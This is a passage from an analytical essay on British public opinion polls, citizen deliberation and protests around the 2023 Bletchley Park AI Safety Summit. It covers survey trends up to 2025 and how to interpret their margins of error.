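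These views are compatible because Labour Together asked what concerned people, while ControlAI asked what they would support. Most people worry about burglary more often than about a nuclear accident, but they still want far stricter rules for nuclear power stations than for door locks. A danger can be unlikely and rarely on anyone's mind but still be bad enough to justify a ban. A ban on superhuman AI also would not have taken away anything respondents already had, so they didn't need to be very worried to support one.

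The government's tracker survey that August found both attitudes. Many people were concerned about AI displacing jobs, especially those without degrees, and many recognised several existential risks. DSIT thought this recognition probably reflected the attention those risks had received in the preceding months. If so, recent headlines may also explain some of the agreement with ControlAI's proposals, though the similar results in January 2025 suggest that the agreement outlasted them.

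Neither poll shows what people thought of the summit's agenda. ControlAI's proposals went well beyond it, since ministers were not planning a treaty to ban anything or a watchdog with powers over companies. The 60% who wanted a treaty might have welcomed the summit as a first step or dismissed it as too weak. Miotti had said in advance that failure would include voluntary measures that relied on companies to govern themselves. The summit did badly by that standard, but probably few of the people YouGov interviewed were applying it.

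Labour Together's ranking shows what people worried about, but they may not have wanted an international summit to deal with their biggest worry. Monitoring at work is mostly a matter for British employment law, so a voter could reasonably have wanted Parliament to deal with it while Sunak talked to the Americans and the Chinese about biological weapons. This reasoning applies less well to misinformation, the top concern, which crosses borders easily, so voters who wanted it on the agenda at Bletchley Park had a fair complaint.

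Savanta's poll for PoliticsHome was the only one that covered both the summit and people's concerns. In it, 70% were concerned about employment prospects and 76% thought it important for Britain to host the summit. At least 46% must have given both answers, so most of those concerned about employment also thought hosting the summit was important.

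## The People's Panel on AI and the protests

The People's Panel on AI was made up of eleven people from across England who spent most of a week considering AI, whereas most people who answered that autumn's polls probably thought about it for a few minutes. The panel followed the summit from London and presented its recommendations the day after the summit ended. Its organiser, Connected by Data, campaigns for the public to have a powerful say over data and AI, and had helped coordinate the open letter criticising the summit.

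The panel spent much of its week at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London and elsewhere in the UK from 30 October to 3 November. The Fringe was separate from the summit and covered much more than frontier AI. Its partners included Google DeepMind, Barclays, Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

### Recruitment and the four days

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for public panels by lottery, wrote to an opt-in list. More than 490 people were interested, and it drew 12 of them at random, using quotas to reflect the population, as Davies reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (2023). The members were aged 22 to 70, half of them women, and ranged from people who could confidently explain AI to complete beginners. They included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners. Tennison and Davies,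 in *Let's give people power over AI*, add that the selection took account of how deprived people's home areas were. One person seems to have dropped out, since Davies named only 11 at the end.

Quotas, like weighting, can't remove self-selection. Everyone on the panel had joined a list and then volunteered for four days in London. The panel probably lacked people who would rather leave such questions to experts, and many who couldn't take the time off. It also had no members from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

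After an introductory video call on 25 October, the members met in London on 31 October. They heard Nick Clegg of Meta speak at the British Library and discussed the day with Abeba Birhane, an adviser from the Mozilla Foundation. On 1 November they tried ChatGPT and talked to scientists at the Hopes and Fears Lab, which KCESP, a Cambridge centre for ethics, science and the public, had brought to London. The next day they watched a recording of a closing session from Bletchley Park and questioned four experts, including a DSIT official. They spent the morning of 3 November agreeing recommendations and presented them that afternoon.

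Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specialises in public discussions, ran the sessions. Its director, Henrietta Hopkins, had worried that six weeks was too little time to set up the project properly, but later said that it had worked without dropping any principles. An evaluator independent of the organisers also followed the week and, in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), called the project "highly ambitious". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for the evaluation, was not independent of the organisers, because it also supported the panel and had a seat on its advisory group.

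### How the members' views changed

On the first call, the organisers asked for one word to describe how people felt about AI. The answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". Tennison and Davies later wrote that the main emotion at the start was fear, which may be right, though the answers look more mixed.

Using the tools seems to have reassured people. When someone asked ChatGPT who the prime minister was, it named Boris Johnson, because its training data ended in January 2022. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, reported that this surprised many members. The scientists also told them that medical AI depends on the data it was trained on. A facilitator concluded that understanding AI's limits "seems to help us be more hopeful".

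A facilitator quoted in the Fringe's own report said that by the end "a number of participants" had fewer fears and a more positive attitude. One member had moved from the middle to being more hopeful. Another was "still on the fence", but with different hopes and concerns. The organisers did not say how many people had moved in each direction, so these remarks show only that some became more hopeful.

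The weaknesses of a 2023 chatbot also gave them little reason for hope, because the summit was mostly about models that companies had not built yet. A person could reasonably become less afraid of ChatGPT without changing their mind about the dangers on the agenda at Bletchley Park.

Learning about AI does not always make people more positive about it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) cites a British survey in which people with degrees were less likely than others to see benefits in facial recognition and some other uses. It also cites an American survey in which concern grew by 16 points in eight months among people who had heard a lot about AI. The panel might have become more worried if it had heard from different speakers during its four days.

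### What the panel recommended

Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, published seven recommendations:

1. A global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with poorer countries included.
2. A British system of governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions.
3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities at school, at work and at home.
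4. Training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps funded by contributions from employers.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, with the panel kept in place.
6. Collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Transparency, for instance through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect companies' secrets but be open to inspection when something went wrong.

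The global body would have gone well beyond the Bletchley Declaration. Members also asked why Britain was not planning stronger laws, and looked to the European Union as an example. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one of them said. These views are consistent with that autumn's polls, in which large majorities supported a watchdog and regulation. The fourth recommendation is consistent with the widespread worry about jobs.

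On the last morning, the panel reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Members were glad that the Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety and liked the comparisons with safety in aviation and nuclear power. They wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, how citizens should be involved, and harms AI was already causing, especially through social media.

Panel members also wanted more on "practical safety systems" for dealing with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The open letter had treated the summit's interest in extreme risks as a distraction from existing harms. The panel seems to have wanted more attention to both, and apparently found the discussion of extreme risks too vague. Because members reviewed the summit and the Fringe together, some of their criticisms may have been aimed at the Fringe.

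None of the review's points was directly about who had been invited to Bletchley Park. The closest were about technologists' power and citizens' involvement.

### How much weight 11 people can bear

The second and fifth recommendations are close to what Connected by Data already campaigned for, so the organisers may have shaped them. The members had attended a Fringe session on giving the public a voice in AI. They had also heard from Marietje Schaake, a Stanford University researcher who had drawn attention at the summit itself to calls for randomly chosen citizens to sit on AI advisory bodies. Judging by the daily bulletins, they heard much less from people who thought decisions about AI should be left to ministers.

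The members seem to have meant what they said. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, reported that most had committed to staying involved. In February 2024 they were still meeting monthly by video call, which the organisers had not planned. But people who have just spent a rewarding week being listened to often recommend listening to the public more. The flight recorder and the training fund are better evidence of independent thinking, since Connected by Data had no obvious stake in either.

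Eleven people are far too few to show how many others agree. If 60% of the country supported a proposal and the rest opposed it, a random sample of 11 people would have a majority against it about a quarter of the time. The panel's members had also volunteered, and they spent days influencing one another. The Fringe report says that "No one group can speak for the entire public" and that the members did not agree on everything.

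The panel is more useful for showing what people might ask for once they have had time to learn. Most of Savanta's respondents did not say they could confidently explain AI, and a poll can offer only the options its client has thought of, which in few cases would have included a flight recorder. At one Fringe session, the panel asked whether the discussion should start from what is good for society instead of from the technology, and a multiple-choice survey cannot record that kind of answer. But this was one group of 11 people with one set of speakers, and it would take several panels with different organisers to show whether informed people generally reach the same conclusions.

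Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) asked organisers to run similar public panels alongside future events and sponsors to pay for them. Connected by Data also offered to help anyone interested in running one, so it had a practical interest in the panel looking like a success. Its *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024) made the fairly modest claim that such panels might influence policymakers without making the decisions themselves.

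### Whether the public was missing

The Ada Lovelace Institute had published its evidence review in October, with the summit in mind. It drew on 30 studies, mostly from the UK: 14 surveys, nine deliberative exercises (in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before reaching conclusions), six sets of interviews or focus groups, and one study that members of the public helped carry out. The review was quick and was not meant to cover everything.

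It found that people's views of AI depended on what it was used for. Nine in ten Britons thought using AI to detect the risk of cancer was beneficial, while 64% worried that employers would rely on AI too much when recruiting. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulation and 59% a way to appeal its decisions.

The institute argued that the public was "frequently overlooked or absent" when governments made decisions about AI, and that the summit's discussions had to include people affected by the technology. In its view, surveys show people's immediate reactions and how common they are, but explain them less well. Deliberation takes longer and can deal with difficult trade-offs.

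This is a reasonable account of the two methods. The evidence that the public wants to be involved is weaker than the review suggests, because it comes mainly from people who were already taking part in juries, public dialogues and similar projects, several of them run by the institute itself. People who had declined to take part might have been happy to leave AI to a regulator.

The review also covers frontier AI only briefly. Many of its studies were about biometrics, health records or data collected during the pandemic. Its evidence on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, came from a single set of interviews and discussions for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Participants were happy for these models to summarise data, but worried about mistakes, bias and jobs.

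Ministers did not accept that they had left people out. In a summary updated on 31 October, the UK Government described an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". It counted 24 events, most of which ministers attended, and said it had engaged with hundreds of individuals, businesses and other organisations. Its partners included the Founders Forum, the British Standards Institution and the hosts of the better-known October events. It also noted that places at the summit were limited.

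Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, objected that this engagement had involved "few (if any)" direct discussions with members of the public. The government's own description largely supports him. Most of the people it mentions represented business, research, charities or the media, though ministers had also met community groups and anyone could send in a question online.

Davies also criticised the summary for suggesting that the government could win trust by telling people more about AI's benefits. This was slightly unfair, because the summary presented this as a view from contributors and stated that nothing in it was government policy. It also included other contributors' view that hearing from the public was important. Ministers could also have answered the charge that the public had no voice at Bletchley Park by arguing that an elected government already represents its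 citizens at an international summit. That is a good argument, but the meetings with organisations were still not a public dialogue.

### The open letter and the protests

The open letter of 30 October came from Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. It called the summit a "closed door event" and said that the people most affected by AI had been marginalised. Its examples of existing harms included being "fired from your job by algorithm" and being refused a loan because of your postcode. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* similarly called the guest list "far from inclusive".

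It is unclear how many organisations signed the letter, and there may have been fewer than 100. Cantwell-Corn wrote of more than 100 civil society organisations, but also of more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners". Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* likewise mentioned "over 100 signatories".

The TUC, which signed the letter, represented unions with 5.5 million members, and the international union federations that signed represented tens of millions more. But union leaders can sign a letter without asking every member, and many members had probably not heard of the summit. The letter is good evidence of what organised civil society thought, but Savanta's questions about who had too much influence over AI policy are a better guide to the views of the wider public.

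The protesters outside Bletchley Park on 1 November had almost the opposite complaint, that the summit was taking extreme risks too lightly. PauseAI (2023), the campaign group that organised the protest, wanted an immediate and indefinite pause in frontier AI development. It praised Britain for leading on safety, but objected to Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, calling a pause premature.

*What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) described high fences, heavy rain and police on foot, bicycles and horses. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer". One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult. A passing resident, John Angus, was more worried about the lack of work in the town, though he also reckoned AI was "going to take over".

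Neither Rowley nor PauseAI said how many people attended. The number was probably well under 300, because PauseAI (2026) described a London march of just over 300 people in February 2026 as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. PauseAI had also joined international protests on 21 October, with a demonstration planned for Parliament Square.

The crowd was small, but a majority in ControlAI's poll two weeks earlier had supported one of the protesters' main aims, a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. Answering a poll, though, takes much less effort than taking a day off work to stand in the rain outside Bletchley Park on a Wednesday.

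## Surveys before and after the summit

Many people who agreed with the protesters in November 2023 had probably agreed with them before the summit. To show that the summit changed anyone's mind, a pollster needed to ask similar samples the same question before and after it, but most polls that autumn ran only once.

Ipsos came closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. It surveyed 5,098 adults on its random-probability panel from 14 to 20 September 2023, six weeks before the summit, and 5,150 from 21 to 27 March 2024, 20 weeks after it.

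| Answer | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Know at least a fair amount about AI | 25% | 26% |
| AI is more of a risk than an opportunity for UK society | 39% | 39% |
| More of a risk for the UK economy | 32% | 33% |
| More of a risk for national security | 52% | 53% |
| More of a risk for me personally | 29% | 29% |
| More of an opportunity for UK society | 19% | 19% |
| More of an opportunity for national security | 13% | 11% |
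| Use generative AI very or fairly often in personal life | 11% | 11% |

Opinion had barely moved. The margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size, where about 39% give an answer, is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.39\times 0.61\left(\frac{1}{5098}+\frac{1}{5150}\right)}\approx 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. A change of less than about 2 points could easily be chance.

The real threshold was probably a little higher because of weighting. Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025), data tables from a later survey of the same panel, lists 127 people aged 16 to 24, weighted to count as 447, and 887 people aged 65 to 74, weighted to count as 451. Weights that uneven across the age groups add about 20% to the margin of error. If the earlier samples were similar, the threshold was about 2.3 points.

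A real change of 2 points would also have passed this test only about half of the time, because chance could have hidden it. Opinion needed to move by about 3 points for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. If 30% of adults had noticed the summit, a 3-point change would have required one in ten of them to come to see AI as more of a risk. A lasting effect of that size is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

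The largest change in the table is the 2-point fall in the share who saw AI as an opportunity for national security. Small percentages have smaller margins of error, about 1.3 points here before allowing for weighting, so the fall might be real. But both figures are rounded, so the actual drop could have been just over 1 point. Ipsos reported no significant shifts.

People who use AI regularly tend to see it as less of a risk, but regular use did not grow between the two surveys, so the spread of chatbots can't have hidden an effect of the summit in this way.

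More plausibly, people changed their minds in opposite directions. Sunak had both warned and reassured the public, and television viewers might have seen reports about cancer cures or about biological weapons. Ipsos drew its samples from a panel of about 25,000 people. If it drew them independently, around 1,000 people answered both surveys. Comparing each person's two answers could have revealed changes that cancelled out, but Ipsos published only the totals.

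The question also could not show whether people who already thought AI was a risk had become more worried, because someone who was mildly worried in September and afraid in March would have chosen "more of a risk" both times.

### Reprinted figures and the extinction question

Ipsos's 2024 report mixes results from the two surveys. Its figures on regulation, including the 60% who thought the government was doing too little, come from September 2023, as do its figures on which groups would benefit or lose out from AI. The 60% therefore doesn't show what people thought of the government after Bletchley, because they answered before the AI Safety Institute existed.

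The report's chart of risks and opportunities also gives the September sample size, 5,098, almost certainly by mistake. Several of the percentages differ from those Ipsos published in 2023, and the text next to the chart describes views as not having shifted significantly since September. If the label were right, most of the comparison in the table above would be invalid.

In September 2023, Ipsos asked how likely it was that AI would lead to the extinction of the human race. This was the question most relevant to the summit's agenda, but Ipsos does not appear to have repeated it.

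| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Likely | 19% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 18% |
| Unlikely | 54% |
| Don't know | 9% |

People who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion either way. Men and people over 65 were more likely than others to call extinction unlikely.

Before Sunak mentioned the most extreme risk at the Royal Society, about 19% of people already took it seriously. Repeating the survey in March 2024 with another sample of about 5,000 could have detected a rise to 21%. Without a repeat, it is unclear whether he persuaded anyone else.

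### Concern rose before the summit

The clearest rise in concern about extinction came before the summit. YouGov (2023) had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. Fifteen months later, in about May 2023, it was 17%, and AI was the only cause on the list to have gained. That survey probably came just before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June.

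ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and senior figures in the field had since compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov found the rise in concern unsurprising after such headlines. Its data rule out the summit as a cause but can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

The rise apparently reflected a change only in what people thought might cause human extinction. Between 9% and 11% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before. AI also remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

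Support for contingency planning rose faster. In the same survey, 64% wanted the government to develop plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. About as many wanted plans for meteorites, or for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. People can approve of a contingency plan without worrying much about the threat, so this result is better evidence that they had come to recognise AI as a danger than of how much they worried about it.

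YouGov's question about people's first thoughts on AI is a better measure of salience. In May 2023, 17% said they thought first of risks to humanity's survival, and 52% said they thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. In results YouGov published during the week of the summit, the figures were 18% and 50%.

Both surveys came before the summit's outcome was known, so comparing them can only show whether opinion changed during the build-up. YouGov published the second as the summit was getting under way, and people probably answered it on 26 October, the date YouGov gives for the question on confidence in government. The government announced and publicised the summit in the five months between them, but the share of people who thought first of human survival stayed about the same.

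The share of respondents with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 68% to 73% in six months, a change in trust rather than in fear of AI. The rise is more than chance would usually produce if the two samples were of similar size, so YouGov slightly overstated the case when it wrote that attitudes on every question in the survey had stayed constant.

In the same survey, only 7% of people said they understood a great deal about what AI was, and 6% said the same about the issues around it. Around another four in ten claimed a fair understanding. Depending on the question, 55% to 63% of those aged 18 to 24 claimed at least a fair understanding, compared with 34% to 36% of those over 65.

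These figures add up to about 20 points more than the 25% who told Ipsos a month earlier that they knew at least a fair amount about AI. A gap that large can't reflect real learning in a month. People may find it easier to claim that they understand what AI is than that they know much about it, and YouGov's use of an opt-in panel may also have contributed. Anyone who compared Ipsos's September figure with a YouGov figure from after the summit could have wrongly concluded that the summit had a huge effect.

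### The government's tracker

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published the third wave of its tracker survey on 6 December 2023, five weeks after the summit, and announced the results in *The tide is changing* (2023). The online interviews had ended on 23 August, so their results do not measure public reaction to the summit.

The fourth wave followed in July and August 2024. The table shows results from both waves and the summer 2022 wave, with the number of people who chose each word converted to a percentage of those who gave a valid answer.

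| Result | June–July 2022 | August 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain it at least partly | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Chose "scary" as the one word for their feelings about AI | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Chose "robot" | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The changes before the summit were larger than the later changes. The share of people who said they could at least partly explain AI rose by 10 points in the 13 months to August 2023 and by 5 points in the following year. "Scary" was the most common word in all three waves. The share giving it rose by about 3 points between the first two waves in the table, which is too much to be explained by chance, and by about 1.5 points between the last two, which is just within the margin of error.

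The later 5-point rise in the share of people able to explain AI is probably real, but growing use of chatbots is a more obvious cause than the summit. According to DSIT, the share using chatbots in their personal lives at least once a month grew from 34% to 40% over the same year. Using a chatbot that often is likely to teach people more about AI than news of a meeting. The fall in mentions of "robot" also fits this explanation, and DSIT thought it might reflect a more realistic understanding of the technology.

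The change in feelings about AI was mixed. The number of people who chose "good" rose from 53 in August 2023 to 116 a year later, even though there were slightly fewer valid answers. "Worry" or "worried" also rose, from 240 to 289, though DSIT may have grouped forms of the word differently in the two waves.

The apparent rise in optimism about AI between DSIT's 2023 and 2024 figures is especially misleading, because DSIT seems to have changed how it sorted the answers. In August 2023, it reported that 14% of people expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 25% a negative one. A year later it reported 43% and 33%. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2023, DSIT counted scores of 8 to 10 as positive, 0 to 3 as negative and 4 to 7 as neutral, which put 58% of people in the neutral category. In 2024 only about 20% were neutral, which suggests that the category had shrunk to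 a score of 5 or so. If so, someone who gave a 7 both times would have moved from neutral to positive.

The share expecting a negative impact rose from 20% in 2022 to 25% in 2023, before the summit. The categories were the same in both years.

Answers to the narrower questions that DSIT repeated were fairly stable. The share expecting AI to have a positive impact went from 51% to 52% for healthcare and from 39% to 41% for education. In both years, people most wanted governments to manage AI carefully in healthcare, the military and banking, at 25% to 29% each.

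Respondents in the third wave also answered a question closer to the summit's agenda, choosing up to three of the greatest risks from AI. Of these respondents, 45% chose job losses, 35% the loss of human creativity and problem-solving, 34% humans losing control of AI, 23% cyber-crime and terrorism, and only 14% biased AI leading to unfair outcomes. The report on the fourth wave gives no results for this question, so it is unknown whether loss of control moved up or down the list after Bletchley.

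Even if the question had been repeated, the results would have been hard to interpret, because the two waves were almost a year apart and the second began shortly after the general election of July 2024. General trust in the government rose from 31% to 38% between the waves, probably because the government had changed.

### Whether people thought of AI without a prompt

YouGov's 17% came from a question that listed AI as an option. In *British public perception of existential risks*, a Rethink Priorities study, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down, without offering a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024, nine months after the summit.

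After weighting, an estimated 9% named AI or robots, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

The drop from 17% to 9% does not mean that concern halved. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people don't think of extinction by AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Others might think of it but worry about looking silly. Most of their respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. The difference between the surveys would probably have been even larger if YouGov's respondents had used all their choices.

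Rethink Priorities had no earlier British survey to compare with this one, so the 9% can't show any change. At most about one in ten people can have come to see AI as a leading threat to humanity because of the summit and still have thought so the next summer, even if nobody in Britain would have named AI beforehand, which is very unlikely. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people volunteer to take part in studies. Its users may be more familiar with AI than most people, which would make the true figure lower.

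The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with awareness of such dangers, has asked almost the same question in a series of four surveys, all of Americans. Otto reports that 7% named AI in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The answers "robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not.

Each survey had only 300 respondents. The last survey before the Bletchley summit and the first one after it differ by 3 points, and the margin of error on that difference is more than 5 points. The later rise from 15% to 24% is too large to be due to chance alone, though Otto calls the method rough and says some people did not take the questions seriously.

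These results can't show a British trend, but they are a useful comparison. A British summit should have had more effect in Britain than in the United States. If awareness was growing among Americans anyway, a similar rise in Britain could have happened without the summit.

### The rise by 2025

Ipsos's figures had changed by mid-2025. From 30 May to 4 June, it surveyed 3,727 people from the same panel in partnership with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports that 39% saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for the economy, while 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. Ipsos's *What the UK thinks about AI* gives the figures for society and national security. The figures for public services and for people personally can be worked out from the group sizes in the data tables.

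| Answer | March 2024 | May–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more of a risk for UK society | 39% | 45% | +6 |
| More of a risk for the UK economy | 33% | 39% | +6 |
| More of a risk for national security | 53% | 59% | +6 |
| More of a risk for public services | 32% | 38% | +6 |
| More of a risk for me personally | 29% | 31% | +2 |
| Know at least a fair amount about AI | 26% | 34% | +8 |

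The margin of error on these changes is about 2 points, or 2.5 after allowing for age weighting. People had become clearly more worried about AI's effect on the country, but not much more worried about its effect on themselves.

The same risk question showed a 6-point rise on four separate subjects a little over a year later, so it was capable of detecting a shift in opinion. This also makes the earlier lack of change across the summit more convincing.

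The rise in knowledge is less certain than the rise in concern about society and the economy. Before weighting, only 26% of the 2025 sample said they knew at least a fair amount about AI. Weighting raised this to 34%, mainly by giving more influence to groups who know more, such as young people. This correction is legitimate, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the 127 respondents aged 16 to 24. Weighting barely changed the shares who saw AI as more of a risk to society (from 46% to 45%) and to the economy (from 40% to 39%). It lowered the share who saw AI as more of a risk to themselves by more, from 35% to 31%.

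In 2025, 26% of workers who used generative AI at work every week saw it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of those who had not used it in the past year. Using AI might reduce concern, but Gilbert and Zandermann point out that people who like AI are also more likely to use it. Concern grew even as AI use spread, so something else must have been pushing it up.

In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the share of people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI also rose, from 62% to 72%, over a period that included the summit. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* dates the first figure to 2023, which could suggest that it was measured around the time of the summit. According to Gilbert and Zandermann, the answers were collected in November and December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared. The second survey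 took place two years later, so the rise could have come at any point in between.

UK Compass's own survey, from December 2025, is one of the most recent. It found that 69% of UK adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. It also found that 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. Concern looks to have risen a lot since the week of the summit, when Labour Together reported that 46% were more concerned than excited about AI and 11% were more excited than concerned.

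But 43% of Labour Together's respondents in 2023 gave neither answer, compared with 12% of UK Compass's in 2025. Among those who took a side, 81% were concerned in 2023 and 78% in 2025. Much of the apparent rise could therefore come from the later survey leaving less room for a middle answer. Some people in the middle may also have become concerned, but the two surveys can't show how many.

Ipsos does not appear to have published later results for the questions it asked before the summit. A newer official survey ran from November 2025 to March 2026, but DSIT says this was its first year, so it has no earlier results for comparison. AI had not displaced older worries, as the cost of living still topped the ONS's list of important issues in August 2025.

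### Why the later rise is not evidence for the summit

If the summit caused the rise in Ipsos's figures, its effect was delayed, because the figures were unchanged almost five months after the summit and rose at some point in the next 14 months. The summit led to the AI Safety Institute and a series of further summits, which could have produced news that worried people later. But the summit's effect would then have been indirect, and those later events had other causes too.

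There are also simpler explanations. The government changed between March 2024 and June 2025, and in January 2025 Keir Starmer announced a plan to make the UK a global leader in AI. Gilbert and Zandermann mention a public argument about AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. Many more people had tried the tools and seen them make mistakes. The most common barrier to using AI was a lack of trust in its output, named by 38%.

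Researchers usually estimate an event's effect by comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not, but anyone in Britain could have seen coverage of the summit. A series of identical surveys in a similar country would have helped, preferably one where the summit received little attention. If concern had risen by 6 points in Britain and not at all in the other country, the summit would at least have been a possible cause.

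The lack of change between September 2023 and March 2024 has limits as well. It is good evidence against a large effect that lasted, but says little about one that faded. Suppose that the share seeing AI as a risk to society jumped by 6 points in the week of the summit, and that the increase halved every four weeks. By the March survey, 20 weeks later, what remained would have been

$$6\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20/4}=\frac{6}{32}\approx 0.2\text{ points}$$

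A survey of 5,000 people could not have detected an effect that small. For 2 points of the increase to remain, it would have had to halve only about every 13 weeks. The 6-point increase and the four-week halving time are invented, but a fairly fast decline is realistic for a news story. In August 2023, while two large data breaches were in the headlines, 36% of the people in the government's tracker who recalled a news story about data mentioned a breach or leak, compared with 17% a year later.

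A third Ipsos wave in the second week of November 2023 would have resolved much of this uncertainty. The closest available evidence is Ipsos's telephone survey from that week, which makes a surge in the salience of AI unlikely but did not measure fear of it. If Sunak's warnings frightened people for a week and were forgotten by Christmas, none of these surveys would have detected it.
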